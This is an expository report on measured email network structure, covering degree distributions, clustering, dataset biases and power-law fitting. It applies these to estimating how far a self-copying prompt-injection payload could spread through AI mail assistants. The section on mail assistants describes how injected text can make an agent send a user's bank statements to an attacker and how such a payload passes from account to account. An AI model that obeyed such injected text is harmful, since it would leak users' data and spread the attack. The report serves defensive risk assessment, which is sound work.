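# Degree distributions and structure of measured email networks

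## What an email network is and how a message can spread through it

An email network is a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) with lines (links) between some of them. The nodes are email addresses, and two of them are linked if the records meet a rule the investigator chooses. Ebel, Mielsch and Bornholdt (2002), in *Scale-free topology of e-mail networks*, linked two addresses if a message had passed between them in 112 days of log files from Kiel University's mail server. Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002), in *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*, drew a link from one user to another if the first user's address book held the second user's address. The Kiel graph has 59,912 nodes, and the address-book graph, from another large university, has 16,881.

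Both graphs show who is in touch with whom, not the cables and servers that carry the mail. Anything that copies itself by email travels along links of this kind, so their pattern limits how far it can spread. That pattern is impossible to see in a drawing of 60,000 nodes, so researchers use a few statistics to describe it, all of which are easy to calculate by hand on a small graph.

### A network of eight addresses

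A small firm's email network might include Ana, who manages the office; Ben and Carl, who work in sales; Dina, a supplier; Eli, the landlord; and Fay, Gus and Hana, the firm's outside accountants. Two addresses are linked if they exchanged at least one message last month. Ana exchanged mail with Ben, Carl, Dina, Eli and Fay. Ben and Carl wrote to each other, and so did each pair of accountants. The network therefore has nine links.

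| Address | Contacts | Degree | Pairs of contacts with a link | Clustering | Average degree of contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben, Carl, Dina, Eli, Fay | 5 | 1 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.8 |
| Ben | Ana, Carl | 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Carl | Ana, Ben | 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Dina | Ana | 1 | no pairs | 0 | 5 |
| Eli | Ana | 1 | no pairs | 0 | 5 |
| Fay | Ana, Gus, Hana | 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 3 |
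| Gus | Fay, Hana | 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Hana | Fay, Gus | 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

The **degree** of a node is the number of different addresses it has links with, so ten messages to the same person add only one. The degrees here sum to 18, twice the number of links, because each link adds one to the degree of two nodes. The average degree is 18/8 = 2.25. The **degree distribution** is the share of nodes that have each degree: a quarter of the addresses have degree 1, half have degree 2, one in eight (Fay) has degree 3 and one in eight (Ana) has degree 5. A **hub** is a node whose degree is far above the average, and Ana is the closest to one here.

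The **clustering coefficient** measures how often a person's contacts are also in contact with each other. A node's score is the fraction of pairs of its contacts that are linked, and nodes with fewer than two contacts score zero by convention. The network's coefficient is the average score over all nodes, which is 4.43/8 = 0.55 in the example. In his review of the field, *The structure and function of complex networks*, Newman warns that a second definition is also widely used. It is three times the number of triangles divided by the number of ways to choose a node and two of its contacts. The example has two triangles and 17 such choices, so this definition gives 6/17 = 0.35. Anyone comparing published figures therefore has to check which definition each study used.

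A **component** is a set of nodes that can all reach one another along links. All eight addresses belong to one component, and each can reach any other in at most three links (Dina reaches Gus in three, through Ana and Fay). Removing Ana splits the component into four pieces: Ben with Carl, Dina alone, Eli alone, and the accountants. In a large network, one component often holds a large share of all the nodes and is then called the **giant component**. In the Kiel network, it held 56,969 addresses, 95% of the total, while every other component had fewer than 150.

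**Communities** are a looser idea. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (Costa, Oliveira and colleagues, 2008) describes them as sets of nodes with dense connections among themselves and sparse connections to the rest of the network. The accountants form one community, with all three possible links present. Ana and her other four contacts form another, with five of ten possible links. Only one of the 15 possible links between the two groups exists, the one between Ana and Fay.

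So far the links have had no direction. Now suppose a link runs from each person to everyone in their address book. Ana's book lists her five contacts, Ben's lists Ana and Carl, Fay's lists Gus, Gus's lists Hana, Hana's lists Fay, and the other three people have no address book. (This is realistic, since Newman and colleagues found address books for only about a quarter of their users.) There are now ten directed links. Ana has an **out-degree** of 5, the number of links from her to others, and an **in-degree** of 1, since only Ben lists her. **Reciprocity**, the share of directed links that are matched by a link in the opposite direction, is 2/10, from the two links between Ana and Ben. A message that mails itself to everyone in each recipient's address book reaches everybody if it starts with Ana, two other people if it starts with Fay, and nobody if it starts with Dina. A component is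 **strongly connected** if every node in it can reach every other by following the direction of the links. The largest such component here consists of the three accountants, Fay, Gus and Hana.

### Power laws and exponentials

A network of eight addresses is too small for its degree distribution to have a meaningful tail. In a large network, investigators want to know how quickly the share of nodes falls as the degree rises, and they use two shapes for comparison. Under a **power law**, the share of nodes with degree *k* falls as *k*^(−α), where α is a positive constant. Under an **exponential**, it falls as e^(−*k*/κ), where κ sets a typical degree.

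Power-law and exponential distributions behave very differently at high degrees. In a power law with α = 2, doubling the degree divides the share of nodes by four, whether from 10 to 20 or from 100 to 200. Because this ratio is the same at every scale, networks with a power-law degree distribution are called **scale-free**. In an exponential with κ = 10, going from 10 to 20 divides the share by 2.7, but going from 100 to 200 divides it by about 22,000, so nodes of degree 200 practically never occur. A distribution has a **heavy tail** if its share of very large values falls more slowly than an exponential, and power laws are one of several kinds that do.

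The two papers of 2002 disagreed about the shape of the degree distribution in email networks. Ebel and colleagues reported a power law with an exponential cutoff at high degrees. Newman and colleagues found that the in-degree and out-degree distributions of their address-book graph both fell off markedly faster than a power law. They also noted that a few nodes had very high degree, whatever the exact form of the distributions.

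### Why a few very large degrees matter

Pick one of the eight addresses at random and its expected degree is 2.25. Now pick a link at random instead, and go to one of its two ends at random. There are 18 ends. Five of them are at Ana, three at Fay, two each at Ben, Carl, Gus and Hana, and one each at Dina and Eli. The expected degree of the address at the chosen end is

(5×5 + 3×3 + 4×2×2 + 2×1×1) / 18 = 52/18 = 2.89.

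The difference arises because an address with five links is five times as likely to turn up at the end of one as an address with a single link. Lee and Jo (2026), in *Friendship paradoxes in networks*, trace the result to the sociologist Scott Feld, who published it in 1991 as the finding that your friends have, on average, more friends than you do. In symbols, the average degree of a node at the end of a link is

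⟨*k*²⟩/⟨*k*⟩ = ⟨*k*⟩ + σ²/⟨*k*⟩,

where angle brackets mean an average over all nodes and σ² is the variance of the degrees. In the example this is 2.25 + 1.44/2.25, again 2.89. The gap disappears only if every node has the same degree, and it grows with the spread of the degrees. Heavy tails make it very large.

Six of the eight people in the table have fewer contacts than their contacts have on average, as the last column shows. Ana has more, and Fay ties. Cantwell, Kirkley and Newman (2020) worked out the theory of this effect in detail in *The friendship paradox in real and model networks* and found that it agreed closely with measurements on many real networks. The last column averages 3.35, which is easy to confuse with 2.89 but measures something slightly different, the average number of contacts held by a random contact of a random person. Lee and Jo point out that this average depends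 on who is linked to whom as well as on the degrees. The standard spreading calculation starts from 2.89.

A message that arrives along a link came from one of the recipient's contacts, so it can spread further only to the others, which number 2.89 − 1 = 1.89 on average. Newman's review calls the number of other contacts the excess degree, and its average is the **branching factor**. If the same nine links were spread as evenly as possible among the eight addresses, six people would have two contacts and two would have three. The average degree would still be 2.25, but the branching factor would be only 42/18 − 1 = 1.33. Concentrating links on one office manager therefore raises the branching factor by about two fifths.

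Hubs can raise the branching factor far above the average degree. Ebel and colleagues report an average degree of 2.88 for the Kiel graph. They also calculate how much clustering its degrees alone would produce, and that figure implies a branching factor of about 57. A higher branching factor lowers the **spreading threshold**, which is the **pass-on probability** (the chance that an infected account infects a given contact) above which one infection can grow into a large outbreak. The branching factor somewhat overstates the number of new infections because it includes contacts the message has already reached by another route. For example, if Ana passes a message to Ben, whose only other contact is Carl, Ana has probably written to Carl already.

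### The email worms of 1999 and 2000

Both 2002 papers studied infections that spread by email. Melissa appeared on Friday 26 March 1999 as a Word document attached to a message. When a user opened it with macros enabled, it mailed itself to the first 50 entries in every Outlook address book the user could read, according to CERT/CC (1999), the incident-response centre at Carnegie Mellon University. If an entry was a mailing list, everyone on the list received it. In a later set of answers, CERT/CC (1999) reported that Melissa had affected more than 100,000 computers by that Monday. Love Letter, in May 2000, mailed itself to every entry in every address book, and within four days CERT/CC (2000) had reports of more than 500,000 affected systems. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Brock (2000) said it multiplied faster than Melissa because it struck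 during the working week and had no limit of 50. Removing the limit increased the number of copies only for users with more than 50 stored addresses. A user with 2,000 would send 40 times as many.

How an infection finds addresses also determines which graph is relevant. Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues illustrate this in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* with Love Letter, which used address books, and Klez, which spread between people who had recently exchanged mail. They also distinguish viruses, which need a person's help to spread, from worms, which do not. By this definition Melissa was a virus, because somebody had to open the document. The everyday phrase "email worm" ignores the distinction, but the distinction becomes useful again when software reads the mail.

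### Mail assistants, prompt injections and payloads

A mail assistant is a language model with access to a mailbox. It may read incoming messages, retrieve older ones, draft replies and send them, though not every product does all of these. Sood (2026), in *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users*, reports that Google's model Gemini summarises long threads and writes drafts, and that Google extended both features to many more workplace and school accounts in November 2026. Mehta (2026), in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*, reported in October that Gmail Live, a voice interface, can search several threads to answer one question. Vendors are most cautious about sending. Gangwar (2026), in *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you*, found signs in the Gmail app of planned tasks that Gemini would carry out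 itself, waiting for a person to confirm before it sends any email.

All of this puts text by strangers in front of the model, alongside the user's request. A **prompt injection** is text from a third party that misleads the model into doing something the user did not ask for. In an example from OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), a user asks an agent to answer the overnight email, one message contains misleading text from an attacker, and the agent finds the user's bank statements and sends them to the attacker. A broad request such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" makes such an attack easier.

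The bank-statement attack ends with one victim. A **payload**, as the word is used from here on, is text in a message that gets an assistant to act on it and also to copy it into further messages. For it to move from one account to the next, several things have to happen in turn:

1. The assistant reads the message, either when it arrives or later, when a search on some other matter brings it up.
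2. The model treats the text as an instruction.
3. It writes the text into an outgoing message, complete enough to work again.
4. That message leaves the account, with or without a person's approval, for one or more of the user's contacts.

The pass-on probability is the chance that this whole chain succeeds for a given contact and that the same text then takes hold in the contact's account. If a person has to confirm each message, the payload needs a human action to spread, as Melissa needed a click. Confirmation protects the next account only if the person reads the draft and notices something wrong with it. Without the confirmation step, the payload is a worm in the strict sense because it spreads without human action.

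Researchers have already described self-copying attacks that spread between language-model agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects the spread of such an attack by assigning every agent the average number of contacts and multiplying that number by the attack's success rate. This method would give the same result for Ana's network and the even one in the example above, because both have an average degree of 2.25. Mail systems have hubs, so assessing how an attack would spread through them requires the measured degrees.

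### What an assessor has to find out

Judging how far a payload could travel through a particular mail system means answering eight questions in order, because most of the answers depend on earlier ones.

1. Which records show the links that a payload could use: messages sent, stored addresses, or everything the assistant can look up?
2. What is the degree distribution of the resulting graph, and how large are its largest degrees?
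3. How many accounts can a message reach if it follows the links in their direction, and in how many steps?
4. How strongly do the contacts cluster, and where do the communities begin and end?
5. Given those degrees, how high would the pass-on probability have to be for a large outbreak?
6. How much do reading delays and changing contacts alter that answer?
7. How often does the assistant in use really pass a payload on?
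8. If the margin is too thin, which accounts should the operator protect first?

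## Choosing the records and building the graph

The assessor must first choose the records, because any link missing from them will be missing from every later calculation. Researchers have built email graphs from mail server logs, address books, collections of mailboxes and traffic copied from a backbone cable. Most wanted to study how people work together, and they discarded messages that were of little use for this. Their graphs that can be downloaded today reflect those decisions.

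### Mail server logs and the boundary effect

A mail server logs the sender, recipients and time of every message it handles. The Kiel log covers every message to or from a student account during the 112 days. It therefore shows everyone with whom a student exchanged mail through that account, but it shows other people's mail only with Kiel students. For example, a bank clerk who wrote to one student and to 300 people who were not Kiel students has degree 1 in the graph.

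The size of this boundary effect follows from the averages that Ebel and colleagues report. The 5,165 student accounts have 14.86 contacts on average, against 2.88 for all addresses. Counting the ends of links, as in the eight-address example, gives the average for outside addresses:

- All addresses together have 59,912 × 2.88 ≈ 172,500 ends.
- The student accounts have 5,165 × 14.86 ≈ 76,800 of them.
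- That leaves 95,700 ends for 54,747 outside addresses, or about 1.75 each.

Students appear to have more than eight times as many contacts as other people, probably mostly because of where the log was kept. The figures are not fully consistent. Every message in the log has a student on at least one end, so students should hold at least one end of each of the roughly 86,000 links, but they hold only about 76,800 ends in total. Ebel and colleagues dropped three mass-mailing addresses, which would explain the gap if they did so for only one of the two averages. Either way, the average for people other than students is below 2.

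Published sizes for the Kiel graph also vary. Moradi, Olovsson and Tsigas (2010), in *Analyzing the Social Structure and Dynamics of E-mail and Spam*, list 59,812 addresses, 100 fewer than the preprint, and 86,130 links. Both counts give an average degree of 2.88 with that many links, so the discrepancy is harmless, though the journal article is the better source to quote. Another version of Ebel and colleagues' paper has only 40,339 addresses, 8,652 of them student accounts, presumably because they processed the log differently.

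*Directed network modules*, a later analysis of the same data, reports 103,701 directed links, only 1,659 of them between students. More than 98% of the links therefore lead to or from an outside address, whose other contacts are mostly unknown. The addresses with the highest degrees were also outside addresses. A payload that reached one of them could spread to many people who do not appear in the graph.

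One remedy is to keep only mail between accounts on the same server, because the log of that mail is complete. Guimerà, Danon and colleagues did this for the University Rovira i Virgili (URV) in Tarragona, Spain, in *Self-similar community structure in organisations*. Their log covers about 1,700 users, from managers and technicians to graduate students, in the first three months of 2002. Further filtering left a connected graph of 1,133 users. The online network catalogue Netzschleuder lists 5,451 links for this graph in its entry *Email network (Uni. R-V, Spain, 2003)*.

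Tyler, Wilkinson and Huberman, in *Email as Spectroscopy*, made a similar choice at HP Labs, Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory in Palo Alto. They started with 878,765 messages logged between 25 November 2002 and 18 February 2003, and kept the 185,773 sent between the laboratory's 485 current employees. They left out external mail because of privacy and complexity. A graph of internal mail avoids the boundary effect, but it omits the route an outside attacker's message takes into the organization and any spread to customers or suppliers.

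Two graphs from a large European research institution show the difference between the approaches. SNAP, Stanford University's collection of network datasets, distributes both. The larger has 265,214 addresses, with a link from one to another if the first sent the second at least one message. Only 34,203 of these addresses both sent and received mail, and SNAP describes the rest as nonexistent, mistyped or spam. That description is surely too broad, because the rest would also include real people who received mail but sent none. The smaller graph, *email-Eu-core network*, contains only mail between members of the institution, each of whom belongs to one of 42 departments. A timestamped version, *email-Eu-core-temporal*, covers 986 people and has a separate link for each recipient of each message. An announcement to 200 colleagues therefore appears as 200 links, which makes this one of the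 more useful public graphs for studying payloads.

### Address books, mailboxes and backbone traffic

Newman and colleagues searched a university computer system for address books in 20 common formats. The system had 27,841 users, but they left out everyone who had not read their mail in the previous 90 days, reasoning that a virus needs somebody to read the message. Of the 16,881 users who remained, 4,581 had an address book. That count is a minimum, since the search probably missed some formats.

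They also removed the many entries for people outside the system. The paper's average of 12.45 entries per book is the 57,029 remaining links divided by the 4,581 books, so the original books were longer on average. There was no record of outside people who listed the university's users in their own books. Newman and colleagues accepted this gap because an administrator can do little about a virus until it enters the system.

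An assessor of mail assistants would have to revisit the 90-day rule, because an assistant that processes mail on arrival can pass on a payload without its user opening the mailbox, even while the user is on leave. Address books have also changed. Many organisations now have a central directory, and an assistant that can search it has a possible link to every colleague, including those the user has never written to.

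The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission published the Enron corpus, the mail of about 150 employees, mostly senior managers, during its investigation of the company's collapse. Netzschleuder's *Email network (Enron corpus)* (2020) describes the version that researchers commonly use. It has 36,692 addresses, about 245 for each mailbox, and two addresses are linked if at least one message went from one to the other. A message between two employees outside the 150 is in the corpus only if a copy reached one of the 150 mailboxes. The boundary effect therefore applies within the company itself, and most Enron employees in the graph have degrees that are far too low.

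The Enron graph's edge count is also easy to misread. Netzschleuder lists 367,662 edges, counting each link once in each direction, and an average degree of 10.02. Wolfram Research's *Enron Email Network* (2017) gives the same edge count but describes the edges as undirected, which would imply an average degree of 20. There are also quite different Enron graphs. *Inferring Relevant Social Networks from Interpersonal Communication* (De Choudhury, Mason and colleagues, 2010) uses one with 4,736 people and 1,063,352 messages, and Moradi and colleagues list another with 9,150 addresses, some of which belong to simulated spammers.

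To build a graph that did not depend on one organisation's server, Moradi and colleagues copied mail traffic from a 10-gigabit link of the Swedish university network for one week in March 2010. They reassembled about 12.5 million emails from more than 400 million packets and took the addresses from the commands that servers use to pass messages to each other. They then used a spam filter to sort the messages that the receiving servers had accepted.

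The full graph has 6.1 million addresses, but only 509,728 of them, about 8%, appear in legitimate mail. About a million appear in accepted spam. Most of the rest evidently come from messages that the receiving servers rejected, and a rejected message never reaches an assistant. The capture omits mail between users within the network, which did not cross the link, and encrypted mail, which the researchers could not read. Mail servers now encrypt most messages in transit, so the same method would capture far less readable mail today.

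| Graph | Addresses | Links | Average degree | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel log | 59,912 | 86,130 | 2.9 | Most mail of outside addresses |
| University address books | 16,881 | 57,029 directed | 3.4 in, 3.4 out | Entries for outsiders, unknown formats |
| URV | 1,133 | 5,451 | 9.6 | Outside mail, one-way contacts, large mailings |
| HP Labs, strict rule | 367 | 1,110 | 6.0 | Outside mail, infrequent contacts, larger mailings |
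| Enron, common version | 36,692 | 183,831 | 10.0 | Mail that never reached the 150 mailboxes |
| European institution, full | 265,214 | 420,045 directed | 1.6 in, 1.6 out | Most mail of outside addresses |
| Swedish backbone, all mail | 6,096,959 | 10,949,763 | 3.6 | Internal and encrypted mail |
| Swedish backbone, legitimate mail | 509,728 | 569,126 | 2.2 | Internal and encrypted mail |

The average degrees in the table differ by a factor of about six. Much of the difference comes from what each group could record and chose to keep, so the column is not a reliable comparison of how sociable the users were.

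### Studies of many firms

Studies in the 2020s have covered far more organisations. Jacobs and Watts (2021), in *A Large-Scale Comparative Study of Informal Social Networks in Firms*, compared 65 publicly traded US companies. They used 1.8 billion messages from 1.4 million users, according to the University of Pennsylvania, where Watts works. Larson, Zuzul and colleagues, in *Dynamic Silos*, analysed the metadata (senders, recipients and times, without the text) of over 360 billion emails in more than 4,000 organisations during 2019 and 2020.

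Knowing a firm's industry and size is a poor substitute for measuring its email, so an assessor cannot rely on a typical graph for, say, a mid-sized bank. *Assembly in populations of social networks* (2018) describes earlier work by Jacobs and Watts on firms with between 2,000 and 200,000 employees. It reports that network structure had effectively no meaningful relationship with performance, industry or other attributes of the firm. *Dynamic Silos* (2021) cites Jacobs and Watts for at least one exception, which is that geographically dispersed organisations have more centralised email networks.

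The organisation chart is not a good substitute either. A study described in NC State's *Teams Forge Communication Shortcuts Across Large Organizations to Keep Information Flowing* compared one organisation's email network with its formal hierarchy and found that shortcuts across the hierarchy were common.

### Rules that turn messages into links

To build a graph from a log of messages, the investigator has to decide whether links have a direction, how many messages make a link, whether both people must have written to each other, what to do with mass mailings and how long a period to cover. These decisions can change the result more than the choice of organisation does.

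Guimerà and colleagues wanted to map working relationships, so they removed all messages to more than 50 recipients and linked two users only if each had written to the other. They argued that bulk mail reveals little about how individuals or teams collaborate. About a third of the 1,700 users then dropped out of the main graph, because they had no remaining links or belonged to a small isolated group. The filters are sensible for that purpose, but people who redistribute the data may not describe them. Network Repository's *ia-email-univ* page gives the URV graph's maximum degree as 71 but mentions neither filter. A user of that page could easily conclude that nobody at the university wrote to hundreds of colleagues at once, but the recipient limit removed any such message.

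The effect of a minimum message count is easiest to see at HP Labs, because several papers use its mail. Tyler and colleagues linked two people only if they exchanged at least 30 messages over twelve weeks, with at least five from each. Adamic and Adar, in *How to search a social network*, required at least six messages each way over about three months. Both groups ignored messages to more than ten recipients. Wu, Huberman and colleagues, in *Information Flow in Social Groups*, kept all messages, including those involving outside addresses.

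| Graph of HP Labs mail | Rule | Nodes | Average degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Any message, inside or outside | 224,514 senders | not given |
| Adamic and Adar | At least 6 messages both ways, no large mailings | 430 employees | 12.9 |
| Tyler and colleagues | At least 30 messages, 5 each way, no large mailings | 367 employees | 6.0 |

The rule of Tyler and colleagues does not link two employees who each wrote to the other once a week, which is about 24 messages over the twelve weeks. The rule leaves out almost a quarter of the 485 employees, some because they used another mail system. Adamic and Adar chose a lower threshold to keep the weak ties between people in different departments, and the average degree in their network is more than twice as high.

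To test the effect systematically, De Choudhury and colleagues took two years of server logs from a large US university and selected the 19,817 people who had sent mail in every semester. For each pair, they counted the messages per year in each direction and took the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two counts. Four messages one way and nine the other give a score of √36 = 6. If one person never answers, the score is zero however often the other writes. They then linked each pair whose score reached a threshold, and raised the threshold step by step.

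| Threshold (messages per year) | Average number of contacts | Average number of people within two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39.3 | 1,845 |
| 5 | 25.3 | 956 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 78 |
| 15 | 2.7 | 16 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 8 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 2 |

The averages leave out people with no links, so the real decline is steeper than the table shows. De Choudhury and colleagues match Adamic and Adar's rule to a threshold of about 5 and Tyler and colleagues' rule to one of about 15. Between those two thresholds, the number of people within two steps of an average user falls from 956 to 16. An assessor who used the stricter graph would think that a payload could reach very few people.

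They also compared thresholds by using the graph to predict a person's gender and status, future email activity, and membership of university schools. Thresholds between 5 and 10 worked best, with gains of up to 30% over keeping every link. However, they suggest that all these tests may depend on the same fact, that similar people are more likely to be in touch. A payload can spread between people who are not similar, so this range may not suit a study of how payloads spread. Their broader argument is more useful here. They argue that there is no single true network behind a set of messages, and that the investigator should choose the links that matter for the process being studied.

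The time window also matters, since degrees can only rise as days are added. In the Swedish data, the graph of legitimate mail has an average degree of 1.63 after the first day and 2.23 after the whole week. Any minimum message count has to suit the length of the window. Godoy-Lorite, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2016), in *Long-Term Evolution of Email Networks*, studied the internal mail of an organisation that grew from 1,081 to 1,522 people between 2007 and 2010, and kept pairs with at least 12 messages a year. Requiring 12 messages in a single month would leave only very close colleagues.

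### Mailing lists and announcements

Godoy-Lorite and colleagues say they chose their filter to keep links that resemble the social ties people report when asked. Tyler and colleagues dropped larger mailings because many were laboratory-wide announcements, which do not help identify working groups. The two-way rules at URV and HP Labs remove the remaining announcements, since few people answer them.

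These filters remove the addresses with the highest degrees. Adamic and Adar explain that the unfiltered HP Labs network has a long tail for two reasons: many outside senders write to just a few employees, and some employees send announcements to a great many people. Filtering changes the shape of the fitted degree distribution as well as its average. A single message can be enough to make a difference in a small network. Suppose that Ana, the office manager in the eight-address example, sends one announcement to all seven other people. She already has links with five of them. Two new links, to Gus and Hana, raise her degree to 7 and theirs to 3. If a payload can use these links in both directions, the branching factor becomes

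(7×7 + 3×3×3 + 2×2×2 + 2×1×1) / 22 − 1 = 86/22 − 1 = 2.91,

compared with 1.89 before. The average degree rises only from 2.25 to 2.75. If Gus and Hana do not reply, a two-way rule deletes both links and the calculation goes back to 1.89.

Mailing lists have a larger effect because they can give the same reach to everyone who may post. In *Modeling and Simulation Study of the Propagation and Defense of Internet Email*, Zou, Towsley and Gong examined more than 800,000 mailing lists hosted by Yahoo in May 2002. List sizes were heavy-tailed, ranging from 4 members to more than 100,000. They point out that a worm that finds a list's address on a computer can reach every member, so someone with a few dozen stored addresses may have a degree of several thousand. Zou and colleagues criticise the address-book study by Newman and colleagues for leaving out mailing lists and the addresses that a worm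 can find elsewhere on a computer.

The objection is sound, but the Yahoo figures cover public lists, which are not a sample of workplace lists, and they count members without showing how many can post. If only a moderator can write to a list of 100,000 people, the list adds 100,000 to the out-degree of the moderator's account and nothing to the others. In the small firm, a list on which all eight people can post would give everyone a degree of 7 and raise the branching factor to 6.

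How a log records mailing lists also needs checking. A message to a list may appear as one message to the list's address or, after the server has expanded the list, as separate deliveries to hundreds of members. In the first case, the list is a node that many people write to, but its links to the members are missing. In the second, the sender gains hundreds of new contacts. The same link rule applied to the same traffic could therefore produce very different hubs, depending on how the log records lists.

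A study of workplace communication can miss a lot by counting only one-to-one ties. *The Effects of Enterprise Social Media on Communication Networks* (2025) separately estimates how companies' internal social media platforms affect one-to-many and one-to-one ties. The estimated effect was 0.133 for one-to-many ties and 0.016 for one-to-one ties, and only the first was distinguishable from zero. Out-degree also became more unequal, while the inequality of in-degree did not change, which suggests that a minority of people gained much of the extra reach.

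### Links that a payload can use

People choose what to forward and to whom, so repeated two-way contact is a good guide to how news or gossip travels. Text that software inserts spreads without that choice. Wu and colleagues found a mild example when they searched the mailboxes of 40 volunteers for web addresses in forwarded messages. Only 41 web addresses had reached more than five people, and 14 of these came from advertisements that free mail services add to the bottom of their users' messages. A payload sent by a mail assistant would spread in much the same way, so the graph should include every route the assistant can use, not only those a person would consider a relationship.

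The available routes depend on what the assistant can do. If it can reply, a one-way message from a stranger creates a usable link back to the stranger. If it can reply to all, a message with 60 visible recipients connects 61 people, or 1,830 pairs, and the URV filter would delete that message entirely. If it can start new messages, it can reach people through the stored contacts, the directory and the lists.

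There is a reasonable argument for taking frequency into account. An assistant writes to close colleagues every day and may never write to a person who once received an announcement. But this is a reason to give links different weights and not to delete the weak ones. Suppose that each message has an independent chance *q* of carrying the payload and infecting the recipient, and that a pair exchanges *n* messages while the payload is active. The pass-on probability for that pair is

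1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

With *q* = 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, a close colleague who receives 30 messages has a 79% chance of infection, so five such colleagues produce 3.9 expected infections. One announcement to 100 people has only a 5% chance of infecting each recipient, but produces 5 expected infections. A rule that required 30 messages would keep the smaller source of infections and delete the larger. In practice the difference is probably greater, because the attempts are not independent. An assistant that ignores the payload once is likely to ignore an identical copy the next day.

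The assessor should still remove rejected messages, addresses that do not exist and senders that cannot receive replies. Accounts without an assistant can stay in the graph with a pass-on probability of zero, which makes it easy to see what would happen if they were given an assistant. Accounts that belong to no individual need a separate check. One company graph in the Netzschleuder catalogue includes seven technical accounts that no employee uses and six accounts that belonged to former employees. A payload may be able to spread through such accounts if software reads and answers their mail, even though a sociologist would leave them out of the graph.

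The safest course is to build two graphs. The wide graph links each account to every address its assistant could write to without approval, including members of any list on which the user can post. If the assistant can search the central directory, almost every account will link to every other, and the degrees will carry little information. The narrow graph links each account to the addresses it sent messages to during a period about as long as a payload would stay active, with lists expanded and one message enough for a link. De Choudhury and colleagues similarly suggest looking at contact within the past week to study short-term diffusion, though their example still requires both people to have written. An assistant that retrieves old messages needs a longer window.

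The narrow graph is the better starting point for measuring degrees because it reflects how people use the system. The wide graph shows what could happen if a payload induced assistants to write to people their users never contact. Neither graph can be complete if it is built from message logs alone. The assessor also has to get the current list members and posting rules from the administrator, since these are usually in the mail system's settings.

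## Measuring the degree distribution and testing for a power law

Describing how the largest degrees are distributed is harder than counting them, because only a few accounts make up the tail and many different curves can closely fit a few points. The choice of curve matters most when someone uses the curve to predict hubs that are missing from the record, such as those in a larger organisation or over a longer period.

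### Plotting the degrees

The usual first step is to plot the **cumulative distribution**, the share of nodes with degree *k* or more. In the eight-address example, all addresses have degree 1 or more, 75% have 2 or more, 25% have 3 or more, and 12.5% (Ana alone) have 5 or more. The cumulative plot has no gaps and is much less noisy than a histogram at high degrees, where most values have one node or none.

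If the share of nodes with degree exactly *k* falls as *k*^(−α), the cumulative share, meaning the share with degree at least *k*, falls roughly as *k*^(−(α−1)). A slope of −1.5 on a log-log cumulative plot therefore means an exponent α of 2.5, and readers who confuse the two distributions will misread a published exponent by one. An exponential distribution has the same scale κ in both forms.

A power law appears as a straight line on a log-log plot, where both axes are logarithmic. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, show that a straight line is weak evidence of a power law, though many investigators have relied on it. They drew 100 values each from a power law, an exponential and a **log-normal**, a distribution in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. All three samples looked roughly straight on a log-log plot.

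The slope of the line is also unreliable. In another test they generated 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5 and then estimated the exponent from them. A line fitted to the logarithms of the histogram gave 1.5, with a stated error of only 0.1. The line is too shallow because the highest values occur once each and form a flat row of points at the bottom of the plot, while values that never occur are left out. Lines fitted to the cumulative distribution did better, at 2.37 and 2.57, but both missed the true value by several times their stated error. A high *r*², the usual measure of how well a line fits, does not show that the data follow a power law, since a line can account for most of the variance in data that do not.

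### Fitting and testing a power law

Clauset and colleagues recommend a different procedure, which has become the standard one for networks. Applied to degrees, it has four steps:

1. Choose a lower bound, *k*min, because a power law rarely describes the small degrees. For each candidate bound, fit a power law to the degrees at or above it and find the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative curves. (This gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.) Keep the bound that gives the smallest gap.
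2. Estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood, which means finding the exponent that makes the observed degrees most probable.
3. Test the fit by resampling. Generate about 2,500 artificial sets of degrees that follow the fitted power law above *k*min and resemble the real data below it. Fit each set afresh and record its largest gap. The p-value is the share of artificial sets with a larger gap than the real data. If it is 0.1 or less, reject the power law.
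4. Compare the power law with other curves over the same range of degrees. For each curve, calculate the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed degrees. The curve with the higher value fits better, unless a further test shows that the difference could be due to chance.

For whole numbers, a good approximation to the exponent in step 2 is

α ≈ 1 + *n* / Σ ln( *k*ᵢ / (*k*min − ½) ),

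where the sum runs over the *n* nodes with degree *k*min or more. The standard error is about (α − 1)/√*n*. The approximation is accurate to about 1% if *k*min is at least 6.

The usual alternatives in step 4 are the exponential, the log-normal and the **stretched exponential**, whose cumulative share falls as e^(−(*k*/κ)^β). With β below 1, it falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential. Another candidate is the power law with an exponential cutoff. It includes the pure power law as a special case, so it always fits at least as well, and comparing the two needs a modified test.

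Passing step 3 is weak evidence for a power law. Clauset and colleagues found that samples of 100 or fewer usually passed even if they came from an exponential or log-normal distribution. They suggest at least 50 observations for a reliable exponent, and about 1,000 in the tail to locate the lower bound well. An organisation with a few hundred accounts cannot supply 1,000 tail observations.

The procedure also treats the degrees as independent draws, but every link adds to the degree of two nodes, so the p-values are approximate for any network. According to *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019), standard maximum-likelihood tests can wrongly reject a power law when the degrees of linked nodes are correlated.

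### A worked example

Suppose that a firm has 200 accounts and that ten of them have degree 10 or more: 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, 17, 20, 26, 38 and 80. To keep the arithmetic short, take 10 as the lower bound. The logarithms of *k*/9.5 add up to 7.05, so the exponent is

α ≈ 1 + 10/7.05 = 2.42,

with a standard error of 1.42/√10 = 0.45. The true exponent could easily be 2.0 or 2.9.

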